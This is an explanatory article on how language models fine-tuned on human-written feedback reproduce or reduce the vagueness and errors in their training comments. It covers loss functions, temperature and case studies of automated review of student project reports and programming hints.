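# Learning from noisy human-written feedback: how fine-tuned language models reproduce the vagueness and errors of their training comments

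## How a model learns from written feedback

Automated feedback generation is the use of software to write comments on work such as essays, computer programs or project reports. Most recent systems use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text and writes by picking one word after another. To make the model comment like a teacher or reviewer, developers collect comments that people have written and train the model further on them. This further training on examples of one task is called fine-tuning.

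The people who wrote the comments were often hurried, unsure or annoyed. Some of their comments are wrong, and many are vague enough to fit almost any piece of work. Whether a fine-tuned model repeats these faults depends on what the training measures, how the finished model picks its words and, less obviously, whether the writers made the same mistakes or different ones.

Suppose a student writes a Python function to return the largest number in a list. It starts with the line `largest = 0`, then goes through the list and replaces the stored value whenever it finds a bigger number. The function correctly returns 9 for the list 4, 9, 2, but for the list −3, −5 it returns 0, which is not in the list. A tutor writes, "Start from the first number in the list, not from 0, or lists of negative numbers will go wrong." The tutor's sentence is the training comment, and together with the function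 it forms one training example. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model can write a comment on a function that was not among them.

Training comments can go wrong in four ways that matter here. All the examples are invented and refer to the function above.

- A comment can be inaccurate: "Your loop skips the last number in the list." It does not.
- A comment can be generic, which means that it would fit many pieces of work equally well: "Good effort, but check your code carefully."
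- A comment can be discouraging: "Start from the first number, not from 0, as anyone who came to class would know."
- A comment can fail to be actionable, so that the recipient cannot tell what to change: "Interesting that you begin with 0."

The faults are largely independent. The discouraging example is accurate and specific, and it includes the exact fix. The remark about beginning with 0 is true and specific to this function, but a student could read it as praise.

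Researchers call faulty training comments noisy, but they define noise differently. *CupCleaner* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software that updates the comments in program code, defines noise as any target text that nobody could produce from the input. By that definition, a true and helpful remark is noise if it depends on a conversation that the model has no record of. An inherited fault is a fault in the model's output that was already present in its training comments.

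### The imitation loss

During fine-tuning, software computes the probability that the model currently gives to the comment a person wrote, and then adjusts the model to make one number smaller. That number is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(comment | work)

The sum runs over all training pairs, and p(comment | work) is the model's probability for that comment given that piece of work. With natural logarithms, a comment with probability 0.3 adds 1.2 to the loss, a comment with probability 0.02 adds 3.9, and a comment with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The probability of a comment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the work and the tokens before it, so the loss is also a sum over tokens. The formula has no term for a comment's truth, tone or usefulness, so this kind of training teaches the model to imitate the comments.

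Why the faults survive follows from a short calculation. Let q(c) be the share of comment c among the comments people wrote on works of a certain kind, and p(c) the model's probability for it. The average loss per comment is then

−Σ q(c) log p(c) = −Σ q(c) log q(c) + Σ q(c) log [q(c) / p(c)]

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) starts from this identity. The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only if p and q assign the same probability to every comment. A flexible enough model with enough data therefore reaches the lowest loss by reproducing the distribution of the training comments, including how often each fault occurs.

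Suppose 30 of 100 comments on similar reports are the same generic sentence, "The report is clear and well organised." Instructors' reviews of student project reports do contain a stock sentence like this about readability. The other 70 comments each name a specific fault, in 35 wordings that occur twice each. A model that reproduces these shares has an average loss of 3.10. Most students would be better off with a second model that produces the generic sentence only 10% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the 35 specific wordings. But its average loss is 3.25, so training moves the generic sentence's share back towards 30%.

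In real collections, each work usually has only one comment, and the model pools works that look alike. Differences between comments that come from information missing from the model's input are then treated as random variation. Kang and Hashimoto found an example in a dataset of news articles and headlines, where one headline mentions "Thursday" although the input text names no day. They classified 300 headlines by hand, and 35% required a fact that was not in the input. The average loss on those headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the headlines that followed from the text. A model can lower that loss only by giving some probability to facts missing from its input, so it will also invent days for other articles.

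### Decoding and temperature

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible comment. Decoding uses these probabilities to produce one output text. The simplest method, plain sampling, picks each comment at random according to its probability, so a generic sentence with a probability of 30% appears 30% of the time.

Most systems first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) set out its definition and properties in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the most probable option, and as T grows, the probabilities approach equality, but the ranking of the options stays the same throughout.

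Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them to sum to 1. Applied to whole comments, this reduces the generic sentence from 0.30 to 0.09 and each of the 35 specific wordings from 0.02 to 0.0004, or 0.014 for all 35 together. After rescaling, the generic sentence has a probability of 0.09 out of 0.104, or about 87%. If the system always outputs the most probable comment, students see only the generic sentence, even though 70 of the 100 writers said something specific.

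These figures are illustrative. Real systems apply temperature word by word, because no computer can list and rescale every possible comment. This difference can reverse the result. Suppose all 35 specific comments open with "Figure" and the generic one opens with "The". The first word is then "Figure" with probability 0.70 and "The" with probability 0.30. Squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, so the generic comment comes out only about 16% of the time. A system that always takes the most probable next word would start with "Figure" and never produce the generic comment. If the 35 specific comments instead open with 35 different words, the first word determines the whole comment, and the generic one again comes out 87% of the time.

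Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying temperature to whole texts differs from applying it word by word. To weight an opening, whole-text temperature raises the probability of each text that could follow from it to a power, then adds the results. Word-by-word temperature adds the probabilities first and raises the total to a power. It therefore favours openings with many improbable continuations, while whole-text temperature favours openings with a few probable ones. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the usual word-by-word procedure "myopic" for this reason. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling step, which depends on the words already written when temperature is applied word by word. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper subtitled *Cutting at Decision Points*, constructs two-word texts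 for which the two procedures give almost entirely different results. A low temperature may therefore make a feedback model more or less generic, depending on where the wordings of its training comments branch, and only a test on the actual model can show which.

### Concentrated and scattered faults

The same arithmetic can also help the student by making the model more accurate than the people it imitates. Suppose 100 people comment on one faulty program. Seventy-seven name the same true bug in the same words, and the other 23 are each wrong in a different way. (A collection of hints that students wrote on faulty programs was also 77% correct.) Plain sampling gives a true comment 77% of the time. Whole-comment sampling at T = 0.5 raises this to 99.6%, and choosing the most probable comment raises it to 100%.

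*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this formally. In its setting, several experts each label a random part of the data, and the model that minimises the loss is the average of the experts. The average's expected score cannot exceed the best expert's, so plain sampling never beats that expert. Sampling at low temperature can, because it works like a majority vote among the experts.

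Zhang and colleagues trained small chess models of 50 million parameters on records of human games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its training data. The researchers suspect that stronger players make less varied mistakes, and the opening and endgame positions they could compare were less varied in the stronger group. Most of the gain from low temperature came from a few positions where a weak player might blunder but most others would not.

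In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, the same group moved from chess to text (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They built a web of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own.

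That result depends on every fact in the experiment having one correct answer, always worded the same way, while the false answers differ from expert to expert. Written feedback rarely meets this condition, because tutors who agree about a bug seldom describe it in the same words. The first three rows of the next table keep the numbers of writers fixed and change only the wording. Each entry is the share of true comments in the output.

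| What 100 people wrote | Plain sampling | Whole comments, T = 0.5 | Most probable comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 true in one wording; 23 wrong, all different | 77% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 77 true, all worded differently; 23 wrong, all different | 77% | 77% | 77% (a tie) |
| 77 true, all worded differently; 23 wrong in one wording | 77% | 13% | 0% |
| 45 true in one wording; 55 wrong in one wording | 45% | 40% | 0% |

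In the last row, most writers share a misconception. No temperature setting removes it, and a low one makes it appear in every output. The third row is worse, because a false belief held by fewer than a quarter of the writers dominates the output just because they all word it the same way. Temperature operates on strings of words, so the agreement among 77 differently worded comments has no effect.

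A fault in training comments is concentrated if one wording of it is more probable than any sound comment on the same work. It is scattered if it occurs in many versions, each less probable than the most probable sound comment. Sharpening the probabilities removes scattered faults and makes concentrated ones more common. The total share of faulty comments, which people usually report about a dataset, does not determine which of these happens.

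Generic comments tend to be concentrated, because a sentence that fits every report can be repeated on every report, while a specific comment has to change with the work. Inaccurate comments can be concentrated or scattered. A slip of attention is likely to be unique to one person, while a misconception is likely to be shared. Abreu and colleagues note that people without expertise often make the same errors. Discouraging comments and those that are not actionable are likely to be concentrated if the writers used stock phrases.

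Abreu and colleagues also found a way to overcome shared errors without voting. If each simulated expert wrote mostly about the facts they knew, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. People who answer questions on a public forum may write this way because they can skip what they do not understand, but an instructor has to comment on every report.

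Agreement can be tested as evidence of truth when answers are short and can be checked. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports such a test for a language model that answered each of a set of maths problems many times. The fewer votes the most frequent answer had, the less often it was correct, and the decline was almost linear. Agreement is therefore decent evidence of accuracy, but it is poor evidence of usefulness, because the comment most reviewers could agree on is often the least informative.

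### Faults that reached the output

The clearest evidence that models inherit flaws from their training data comes from code summarisation, a related task in which a model describes in one sentence what a piece of code does. The training data are descriptions that programmers left in their code. In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined four widely used datasets and found that between 31% and 66% of the pairs of code and description in each were defective, usually because the people who compiled the data had processed it carelessly. Some descriptions broke off mid-sentence, and others still contained remnants of HTML tags, the formatting marks used on web pages.

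The models reproduced both the leftover formatting tags and the unfinished sentences in their training data. For a function that returns the value of a table cell, three models trained on the uncleaned data wrote "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". The two stray instances of "code" come from the tag that marks program text, and the dangling "and" matches the unfinished sentences in the data. In another description, the models twice wrote a stray "em", from the tag for emphasis. After Shi and colleagues removed or repaired the defective pairs and retrained the models, these errors disappeared from both examples.

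Even in the dataset where tags did the most damage, only about 24% of the descriptions contained them. But the tag words appear in particular places, around variable names, and Shi and colleagues attribute the copying to such patterns. A model favors what usually comes next at a given point in the text, so a fault that is rare in the dataset as a whole can still dominate in the places where it occurs.

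Across the four datasets, cleaning raised the three models' BLEU-4 scores by 27%, 21% and 24%. (BLEU-4 measures the overlap of word sequences, up to four words long, between a generated text and a human reference.) Random subsets of the same size as the cleaned data brought no comparable gain, so the reduction in data does not explain the improvement. The scores may overstate the gain, though, because the test data were cleaned in the same way, and a model that no longer writes "code" in odd places matches cleaned references better for that reason alone. One of the three models also works by copying the description of the most similar code, so it inevitably inherits any flaws in that description. All three models are older designs, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

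Liang and colleagues left the test data unchanged. They scored each training example by how well the change in the comment matched the change in the code, and discarded the low-scoring examples, which made up more than 30% of one dataset. BLEU-4 rose from 57.54 to 60.72, and the share of outputs identical to the human text rose from 19.97% to 21.6%. The gain is far smaller than the one Shi and colleagues reported, but it shows that the discarded examples had made the model worse overall.

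A model can also be faultier than its training data. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied chat datasets in which one speaker receives a short text and is supposed to draw on it. They counted a response as hallucinated if the text did not support everything in it, even if the response was true. In the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, 62% of the human responses were at least partly hallucinated, compared with 81% of the responses from a fine-tuned GPT-2. The share of responses with no support at all was 20% for the humans and 66% for the model.

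A model that imitated its training data perfectly would have stayed at 62% under plain sampling, so something beyond the data contributed to the rise to 81%. Dziri and colleagues generated the responses with a sharpening method, in which the model chose each word from only the most probable options that together held 60% of the probability. This may have amplified a concentrated fault, because about half of the human hallucinations were opinions and personal remarks, which fit many conversations, much as a generic comment fits many reports. However, Dziri and colleagues did not isolate a cause. They suspect instead that the most probable response is usually the supported one, and that random choice among alternatives introduces hallucinations.

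One of their other models had control signals that its designers had added to steer it towards supported statements. Its rate of hallucination fell to 36%, well below that of the humans, but 42% of its responses were supported but uncooperative. Most of these copied large pieces of the given text with little regard to what the other speaker had said.

### Changing the loss

The ordinary loss trains a model to reproduce every comment, so one remedy is to leave some examples out of the loss. Kang and Hashimoto proposed a method for this called loss truncation. The model first trains on all the examples for a while, then ignores those with the highest loss, on the assumption that examples to which it assigns very low probability are probably invalid. This was reasonable for the headline data, where more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained facts that were not in the input.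 Kang and Hashimoto set the method to ignore 60% of the examples, and after training they chose outputs from the most probable tenth of the samples. Human raters scored the factual accuracy of the resulting headlines at 3.79, against 3.63 for headlines written by journalists and 2.96 for plain sampling from a model trained with the ordinary loss. The models were small by present standards, but many later methods have built on the idea.

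When the training data is feedback, ignoring the examples with the highest loss can remove specific comments and keep generic ones. In the set of 100 comments on reports, the generic sentence has a loss of 1.2 and each specific comment has a loss of 3.9. Ignoring 60% of the examples therefore removes 60 of the 70 specific comments and none of the generic ones, which raises the share of the generic sentence from 30% to 75%. The method treats improbability as a sign of error, but a review comment is just as often improbable because the reviewer read the report.

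More recently, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Log Likelihood* when it helps to give little weight to single words that the model finds improbable. They compared the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives a word, with alternatives that include −p and a version of −log p that skips every word with a probability below 0.2. In mathematics, where the models gave the training texts high probabilities before fine-tuning, the alternatives did clearly better. For one model with seven billion parameters, the average score over five tests was 22.7 with −log p, 36.5 with −p and 38.2 with the threshold. In medical reasoning, −log p and −p performed about equally. On puzzles that were not in the models' earlier training data, −log p was better, because the improbable words were what the model had to learn.

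Li and colleagues point out that using −p as the loss amounts to maximising the average accuracy of prediction. Someone who has to guess which of the 100 comments comes next will be right most often by guessing the generic sentence every time. Training with this loss builds the effect of a very low temperature into the model itself, so no decoding setting can bring back the 35 specific wordings. Losing them is worthwhile if the faults are scattered, but not if they are concentrated.

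*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of methods with one formula. At each position, the training target gives a share γ to the word the person wrote and 1 − γ to some other distribution over possible words. Ordinary fine-tuning sets γ to 1, which treats every observed word as the only right one. Methods that only reduce the weight of a suspect word fill the remainder with the model's current predictions, which teaches it nothing new at that point. Xie and colleagues instead set γ to the model's own probability for the observed word and fill the remainder partly from a second, teacher model. This did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that they tried.

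With a good teacher, such a model could learn something sound from a comment that is wrong in an unusual way, but stock phrases would mostly go uncorrected. Once the model has seen "The report is clear and well organised" a few hundred times, it predicts every word after the first with close to complete certainty, so γ is near 1 and the teacher has almost no effect.

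## Instructor reviews of student project reports

In *Automated Feedback Generation for Student Project Reports*, Jia, Young and colleagues (2022) describe a real stock sentence like the one in the worked example, which they found while testing Insta-Reviewer, a system that writes reviews of student project reports.

The reports come from a graduate course in object-oriented software development at North Carolina State University. Groups of two to four students changed or tested the code of an open-source program called Expertiza and documented their work on a wiki page, which the instructor then reviewed. There are 484 reports with reviews, from twelve semesters between 2015 and 2021. The reviews average 55 words, and one in twenty has 13 words or fewer. In many, the instructor praises the writeup and then mentions something missing. A few include details that only a careful reader could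 supply. In one, the instructor objects to a test that sends emails to a real person's address.

### How Insta-Reviewer works

BART, the language model that writes the reviews, accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and about three quarters of the reports are longer than that. The system therefore begins by choosing which sentences of the report to keep. It draws 1,000 random selections of sentences and gives each selection S a score:

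Q(S) = β · tokens(S) − Σ p(w) log p(w)

p(w) is the share of the selection's words that are w. The sum with its minus sign is the entropy, which is high when a selection uses many different words about equally often. With β set to 5/1024, the first term adds at most 5 points for length, and any selection over the limit scores minus infinity. The system then makes sentences that appear often in the best 5% of selections more likely to be drawn, and draws again until the cutoff for the best 5% has stayed the same for three rounds. The score rewards varied vocabulary but does not measure whether an instructor would want to comment on a sentence. Jia and colleagues think this step may discard some of the passages that specific suggestions refer to.

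Next they fine-tuned BART on 434 of the shortened reports, each paired with its review, and kept another 50 for testing. They generated reviews with diverse beam search, which extends several probable partial texts at once and keeps the most probable extensions. Insta-Reviewer keeps four, in two groups that the method forces to differ from each other. The method still searches for probable texts, so its output is much closer to the most probable review than to a random sample.

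### What the ratings measured

Human raters scored the instructor's review and the generated review of each test report. They rated readability from 0 to 4. A review got one point for suggestions if it made at least one valid suggestion, and one point for problems if it named at least one issue that needed attention. Tone scored 1 if positive, 0.5 if neutral and 0 if negative. Factuality was the share of a review's statements that were true. The table gives all scores as percentages. Its last column gives the scores for a simpler version of the system, which cuts off each report after 1,024 tokens instead of selecting sentences.

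| | Instructor | Insta-Reviewer | BART with the report cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 100 | 94 | 82 |
| Suggestions | 82 | 66 | 58 |
| Problems named | 90 | 96 | 94 |
| Positive tone | 93 | 95 | 93 |
| Factuality | 100 | 84.8 | 76.8 |

Insta-Reviewer's apparent lead over the instructors at finding problems is small. In a test of 50 reports, 48 of its reviews (96%) named at least one problem, compared with 45 of the instructors' (90%). A review gets full marks for a single problem of any kind, and Insta-Reviewer tended to name problems that many reports share, such as a missing test plan. For one report, the instructor wrote that certain files "should be downgraded" and that changes to the database schema should appear as migrations. The generated review of the same report called the page "very short" and asked for more explanation of the changes, but still scored 100 for problems.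 Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate the quality of the generated reviews for this reason.

The model fell 16 points behind on suggestions, which are harder to produce from a stock of common remarks. Jia and colleagues suspect that suggestions vary too much from report to report for the model to learn the pattern.

Automatic scores are no better a guide to whether a review is useful. A review that contained a false statement and no valid suggestion scored 45.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a generated review shares with the instructor's, while a review with perfect human ratings scored 27.5. Training on 50 reviews instead of 434 lowered the average ROUGE-1 score from 28.5 to 24.3, and the margins of error overlap. The drop may be this small because ROUGE-1 mostly rewards phrases that instructors often repeat, which a model can learn from a few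 dozen reviews.

### One sentence in two thirds of the reviews

Jia and colleagues read the 50 generated reviews and found that 33 of them (66%) contained the sentence "the writeup is very readable" or the same sentence with "quite" for "very". About 61 of the 434 instructor reviews used for training (14%) contained it. Under plain sampling, a model that reproduced the training shares exactly would have written the sentence in about seven of 50 reviews, so chance cannot explain the difference.

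Jia and colleagues suspect that the model repeated the sentence because it was frequent in the training reviews, but they ran no experiment to test this. They could have deleted the sentence from the training reviews, retrained the model and looked at what replaced it. A simpler test would have been to draw plain samples from the existing model. If the sentence had then appeared in about 14% of reviews, the cause would be the search for probable texts. If it had stayed near 66%, the cause would be what the model learned.

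Decoding seems the more likely cause, because a search for probable text favours a sentence that many reviews share over openings that each occur once or twice. An informal observation by Jia and colleagues, reported without figures, also suggests this. When the search kept more partial texts, the reviews became more accurate and less specific, and keeping fewer had the opposite effect. One would expect this if the most probable reviews consist of safe remarks that fit most reports.

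They do not think the repetition is necessarily a drawback, and the sentence may well be true of most reports, but repeating it removes most of its value as information. A group learns something about its report from praise that only one group in seven gets, but very little from praise that two in three get.

### False statements from accurate reviews

The sentence about readability is a mild fault that the model learned from the instructors' reviews and made almost five times as common. Raters found every statement in the instructors' reviews of the test reports to be true, but 15.2% of the model's statements were false or ambiguous. The training reviews were likely about as accurate, since they come from the same course, so the model probably did not simply copy its errors from them.

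The model could, however, have learned to make false criticisms from accurate training comments. "The test plan is not described" is correct for some reports and wrong for others, so a model that learns the sentence without learning when it applies will criticize some reports falsely. The model also sometimes garbled a familiar complaint. One instructor objected that readers had to work out what the code did by reading it, but the generated review of the same report recommended that the reader "read the code to figure out what they test".

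Other false statements probably arise because the model never received some of the information that instructors had. Insta-Reviewer ignores all images, but instructors comment on them. One noted that a group had photographed its screen with a phone instead of taking screenshots. The remark was true and useful, but nobody could have written it from the text alone. A model trained on such remarks learns to comment on images missing from its input, much as the headline model learned to invent days of the week. Jia, whose 2024 dissertation *Perceive, Generate, Evaluate* continues the project, quotes a generated complaint that "the screenshots are not very large", although the model's input contained no image.

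Results from the simpler version of the system support this explanation. It also received up to 1,024 tokens, but only from the beginning of each report, and 23.2% of its statements were false or ambiguous. Selecting sentences from the whole report cut that share by about a third, even though the reviews used for fine-tuning were the same. But a longer input limit alone is not enough. BigBirdPegasus, a model that accepts 4,096 tokens, had a factuality score of only 23.4 and named a problem in 12% of its reviews. Jia and colleagues could not rule out that it would do better with more than 434 training examples.

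In the dissertation, Jia replaces factuality with a stricter measure, faithfulness, and Insta-Reviewer's score drops from 84.8 to 72.9. A statement is unfaithful if it contradicts the report or if nothing in the model's input supports it, even if it is true. One generated review asked for the code in a larger font. The font was indeed small, but the model had no information about font sizes, so the request counted as unfaithful. Some of the 27.1% of statements counted as unfaithful are therefore true by chance. The instructors still score 100, but they had seen the whole report, including its pictures. The remark about the phone would also have counted as unfaithful if it had been judged against only the text that the model received.

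### A newer model on the same reports

In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared the fine-tuned BART with GPT-4, a much larger model that they did not fine-tune. They told GPT-4 to act as an instructor and showed it five randomly chosen reports from the training data, with their reviews. Two annotators then checked both models' feedback on the 50 test reports.

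| Share of generated content | Contradicts the report | Neither supported nor contradicted | Unfaithful in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

GPT-4 contradicted the reports less often than BART, but its total share of unfaithful content overstates the improvement. GPT-4 tended to begin by summarising the report, which lowered that share because the summaries were accurate, but they were of no use to the students who had written the report. Jia and colleagues suspect that BART had learned misleading associations from the training reviews, while GPT-4 had too little knowledge of the subject and gave irrelevant advice.

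Generic comments also appeared without fine-tuning. The one published GPT-4 review includes a request for "detailed examples or code snippets" and a recommendation to add a table of contents, which the report already had. GPT-4 was given only five of the course's reviews, so this advice more likely comes from its earlier training than from the instructors. A single review is weak evidence, but *CoGrader* (2025), a paper on a language-model tool for grading project reports with instructors, also lists overly generic feedback and misread arguments as common problems of such models. The studies it cites for this date from 2023, and GPT-4 is several generations behind the best models of 2026, so neither source shows how often current models make these mistakes.

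### Catching unfaithful statements

Software that recognised unfaithful sentences could remove them before students saw them. To test this, Jia and colleagues had BART write five reviews of each test report under different decoding settings and labelled all 1,430 sentences by hand. About 29% contained something unfaithful. Even people found it fairly hard to recognise these sentences. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

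They tried two detectors of unfaithful sentences. They gave the report and one sentence of the review to a version of BART trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and they asked GPT-3.5 to make the same judgement. They measured each detector by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful sentences that it flags). On unfaithful sentences, BART scored 39.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.8%. Fine-tuning on the labelled sentences raised these scores to 54.0% and 57.2%.

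A filter with that last score would help only moderately. If its precision and recall were both 57.2%, removing every sentence it flagged would lower the share of unfaithful sentences from 29% to about 17%, but more than four in ten of the removed sentences would have been faithful. Jia and colleagues judged the detectors too unreliable for practical use.

Checking whether a review contains a suggestion, names a problem or sounds positive was much easier than checking whether it is faithful to the report, which requires reading the report as well as the review. With 150 labelled examples of generated reviews, a classifier in Jia's dissertation agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.93, slightly above the agreement between two people. On reviews that students had written about each other's projects, it reached only 0.80 after 1,000 examples. Jia suggests that the classifier did better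 on generated reviews because they reuse the same sentence patterns, such as "I would have liked to see", while students' phrasing varies.

### In the classroom

When instructors first used the system, they removed the false statements by hand before students received the reviews. Jia and colleagues report that the instructors found the reviews beneficial and said they saved considerable grading work, but that false statements were the main obstacle to running the system without supervision.

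In a later trial, described in *LLM-generated Feedback in Real Classes and Beyond*, Jia, Cui and colleagues emailed reviews to 82 students in 28 project groups. They chose the fine-tuned BART over a prompted model because it came closer to the instructor's tone and style. The model, now trained on all 484 pairs, wrote three reviews of each report with different settings, and the researchers picked the best one by hand. Even so, two of the three sample reviews in the paper begin with "The writeup is quite readable".

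Students gave the reviews an average of 8.1 out of 10 overall. On scales from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.0 for helpfulness, 3.9 for accuracy and 4.3 for comprehensiveness. Opinions varied most on whether such reviews could replace the instructor's. The average was 3.3, with half of the 28 respondents answering 4 or 5 and six answering 1.

The written comments are less favourable than the scores. One respondent was told in the review to add screenshots and explain the tests more, "But they were already in place." Another found a suggestion helpful but thought the review "generic rather than document specific". The researchers had found the same two weaknesses in the test reviews.

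The scores are weak evidence of quality. Students rated reviews that the researchers had selected, and they did not rate the instructor's reviews on the same scales. The response rate is also unclear. Jia and colleagues write that the questionnaire went to each group, in which case the 28 responses would cover every group. But Jia writes in the dissertation that it went to each student, in which case only about a third responded. Jia adds that students may have hesitated to criticise the system.

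The researchers interviewed the instructor after he had read all the reports and the generated reviews. He was cautiously optimistic, but he wanted the reviews to be more faithful and specific, and he wanted control over their tone and focus. He thought sending them straight to students was risky and preferred to use them as first drafts, which had already saved him time when he wrote his own reviews.

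## Student-written hints on faulty programs

The instructors' reviews of project reports were accurate, but the model trained on them still made false statements. By contrast, almost a quarter of the hints in a collection from the University of Auckland were wrong, but two small models trained on them were wrong only a little more than half as often. This is the strongest evidence against the view that training on faulty comments makes a model faulty.

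In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a model that comments on programs as a fellow student would. They collected their training comments by learnersourcing, which means having learners produce useful material as part of their coursework.

### Collecting the hints

About 750 students, most with little or no prior programming experience, took an introductory course in C. In a lab exercise near the end of the course, they acted as tutors. Each student received three faulty programs, one for each of three problems: adding up the positive numbers in a list, reporting whether a list has more positive or negative numbers, and averaging rainfall figures. Experts had chosen ten faulty programs for each problem. In one of them, the line `sum += i;` adds up the positions of the positive numbers instead of the numbers themselves.

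Before writing a hint, students had to find an input on which the program failed and give both the wrong output and the right one. On the first problem 67.9% managed this, but only 41.6% and 42.4% did on the other two. Every student then received a good test case and a corrected version of the program, so they could see the answer while writing the hint.

The exercise produced 1,920 hints, ranging from 1 to 295 words. Pădurean and colleagues removed only the 17 that were shorter than 5 words or longer than 200, which left 1,903 for training. This filter did not check whether the hints were correct.

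Experts rated a random sample of 300 hints, 100 per problem, and counted a hint as correct if it gave correct information that could help with debugging. Overall, 77.3% of the hints were correct. The figure was 84.3% for hints from students who had found a failing test and 68.0% for hints from those who had not, even though both groups had seen the corrected program. The ratings involve some judgement, as two experts who first rated the same 30 hints reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. One of them then rated the whole sample.

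The exercise therefore provides a rough quality label without extra annotation. Training only on hints from students who had found a failing test would lower the share of wrong hints from 22.7% to 15.7% and, judging by the sample, keep 57% of the data. Pădurean and colleagues did not try this. They caution that anyone who trains on students' work has to protect the students' data, respect their rights in what they wrote, and tell them how it will be used.

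The experts also recorded whether each hint gave a fix, named a variable or cited a line number. They did not rate vagueness or tone, so the study provides evidence about inaccurate training comments but little about generic or discouraging ones.

### More accurate than the students

Pădurean and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B. They compared the fine-tuned models with the original versions and with larger models from OpenAI. Every model received the problem description, a failing test, the faulty program and the corrected program.

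The basic prompt asked only for feedback. The engineered prompt, which followed earlier expert designs, asked for an explanation of the bugs and then for a friendly hint of one or two sentences that did not reveal the answer. The fine-tuned models received the basic prompt with added formatting instructions. Two experts rated each model's hints on all 30 programs.

| Source of the hints | Correct | Average words | Gives a fix | Names a variable | Cites a line number |
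|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77.3% | 46.1 | 46.0% | 36.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama3-8B, basic prompt | 56.7% | 256.3 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama3-8B, engineered prompt | 71.7% | 27.8 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 47.7 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| Phi3-3.8B, basic prompt | 55.0% | 210.6 | 100.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi3-3.8B, engineered prompt | 80.0% | 25.7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
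| Phi3-3.8B, fine-tuned | 88.3% | 68.0 | 98.3% | 60.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, basic prompt | 81.7% | 411.3 | 96.7% | 100.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, engineered prompt | 96.7% | 35.6 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of both small models by at least 30 points over the basic prompt, making them more accurate than the students. GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did even better with the engineered prompt and no student hints, with GPT-3.5 Turbo reaching 90.0%. A college that cared only about accuracy would have done better to prompt a larger model. The reasons to use the small models are lower cost, privacy and, if students prefer it, feedback that sounds like a peer's.

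Each model's score comes from only 60 ratings of 30 hints, and fine-tuned Phi3's lead over Phi3 with an engineered prompt amounts to five ratings. The fine-tuned Llama3 got 26 of 30 hints correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%. That range includes the students' 77.3%. The improvement over the basic prompt is large and appears in both models, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the lead over the students is less certain.

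### What raised the accuracy

Pădurean and colleagues call the improvement surprising. They suggest that fine-tuning made the models more familiar with the domain and that shorter output left fewer chances for error.

Brevity explains part of it, because each extra suggestion is another chance to be wrong. With the basic prompt, Llama3 correctly identified the bug in the summing program but also recommended a check for missing input, more comments in the code and a faster algorithm for large lists.

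But brevity is not enough. Llama3's replies to the basic prompt averaged 32.2 sentences and were correct 56.7% of the time. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing an error, that chance would be about 1.8%, and replies to the engineered prompt, which averaged 3.3 sentences, would have been correct about 94% of the time. They were correct 71.7% of the time. The errors must be concentrated in the sentences that diagnose the bug, which a shorter reply still needs. The fine-tuned models were also more accurate than the engineered prompt, even though their hints were longer.

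This may be because the engineered prompt forbids the model to give the answer. On the summing program, Llama3 asked a good question, whether the student meant to add positions or values, but then advised, "Take a closer look at the condition in your if statement", although the condition was correct. After fine-tuning, the model Pădurean and colleagues tested could state the error directly: "Rather than adding the value of the element, you are adding the index". A prompt that asked for two or three sentences and let the model give the fix would have made a fairer comparison, but they did not test one.

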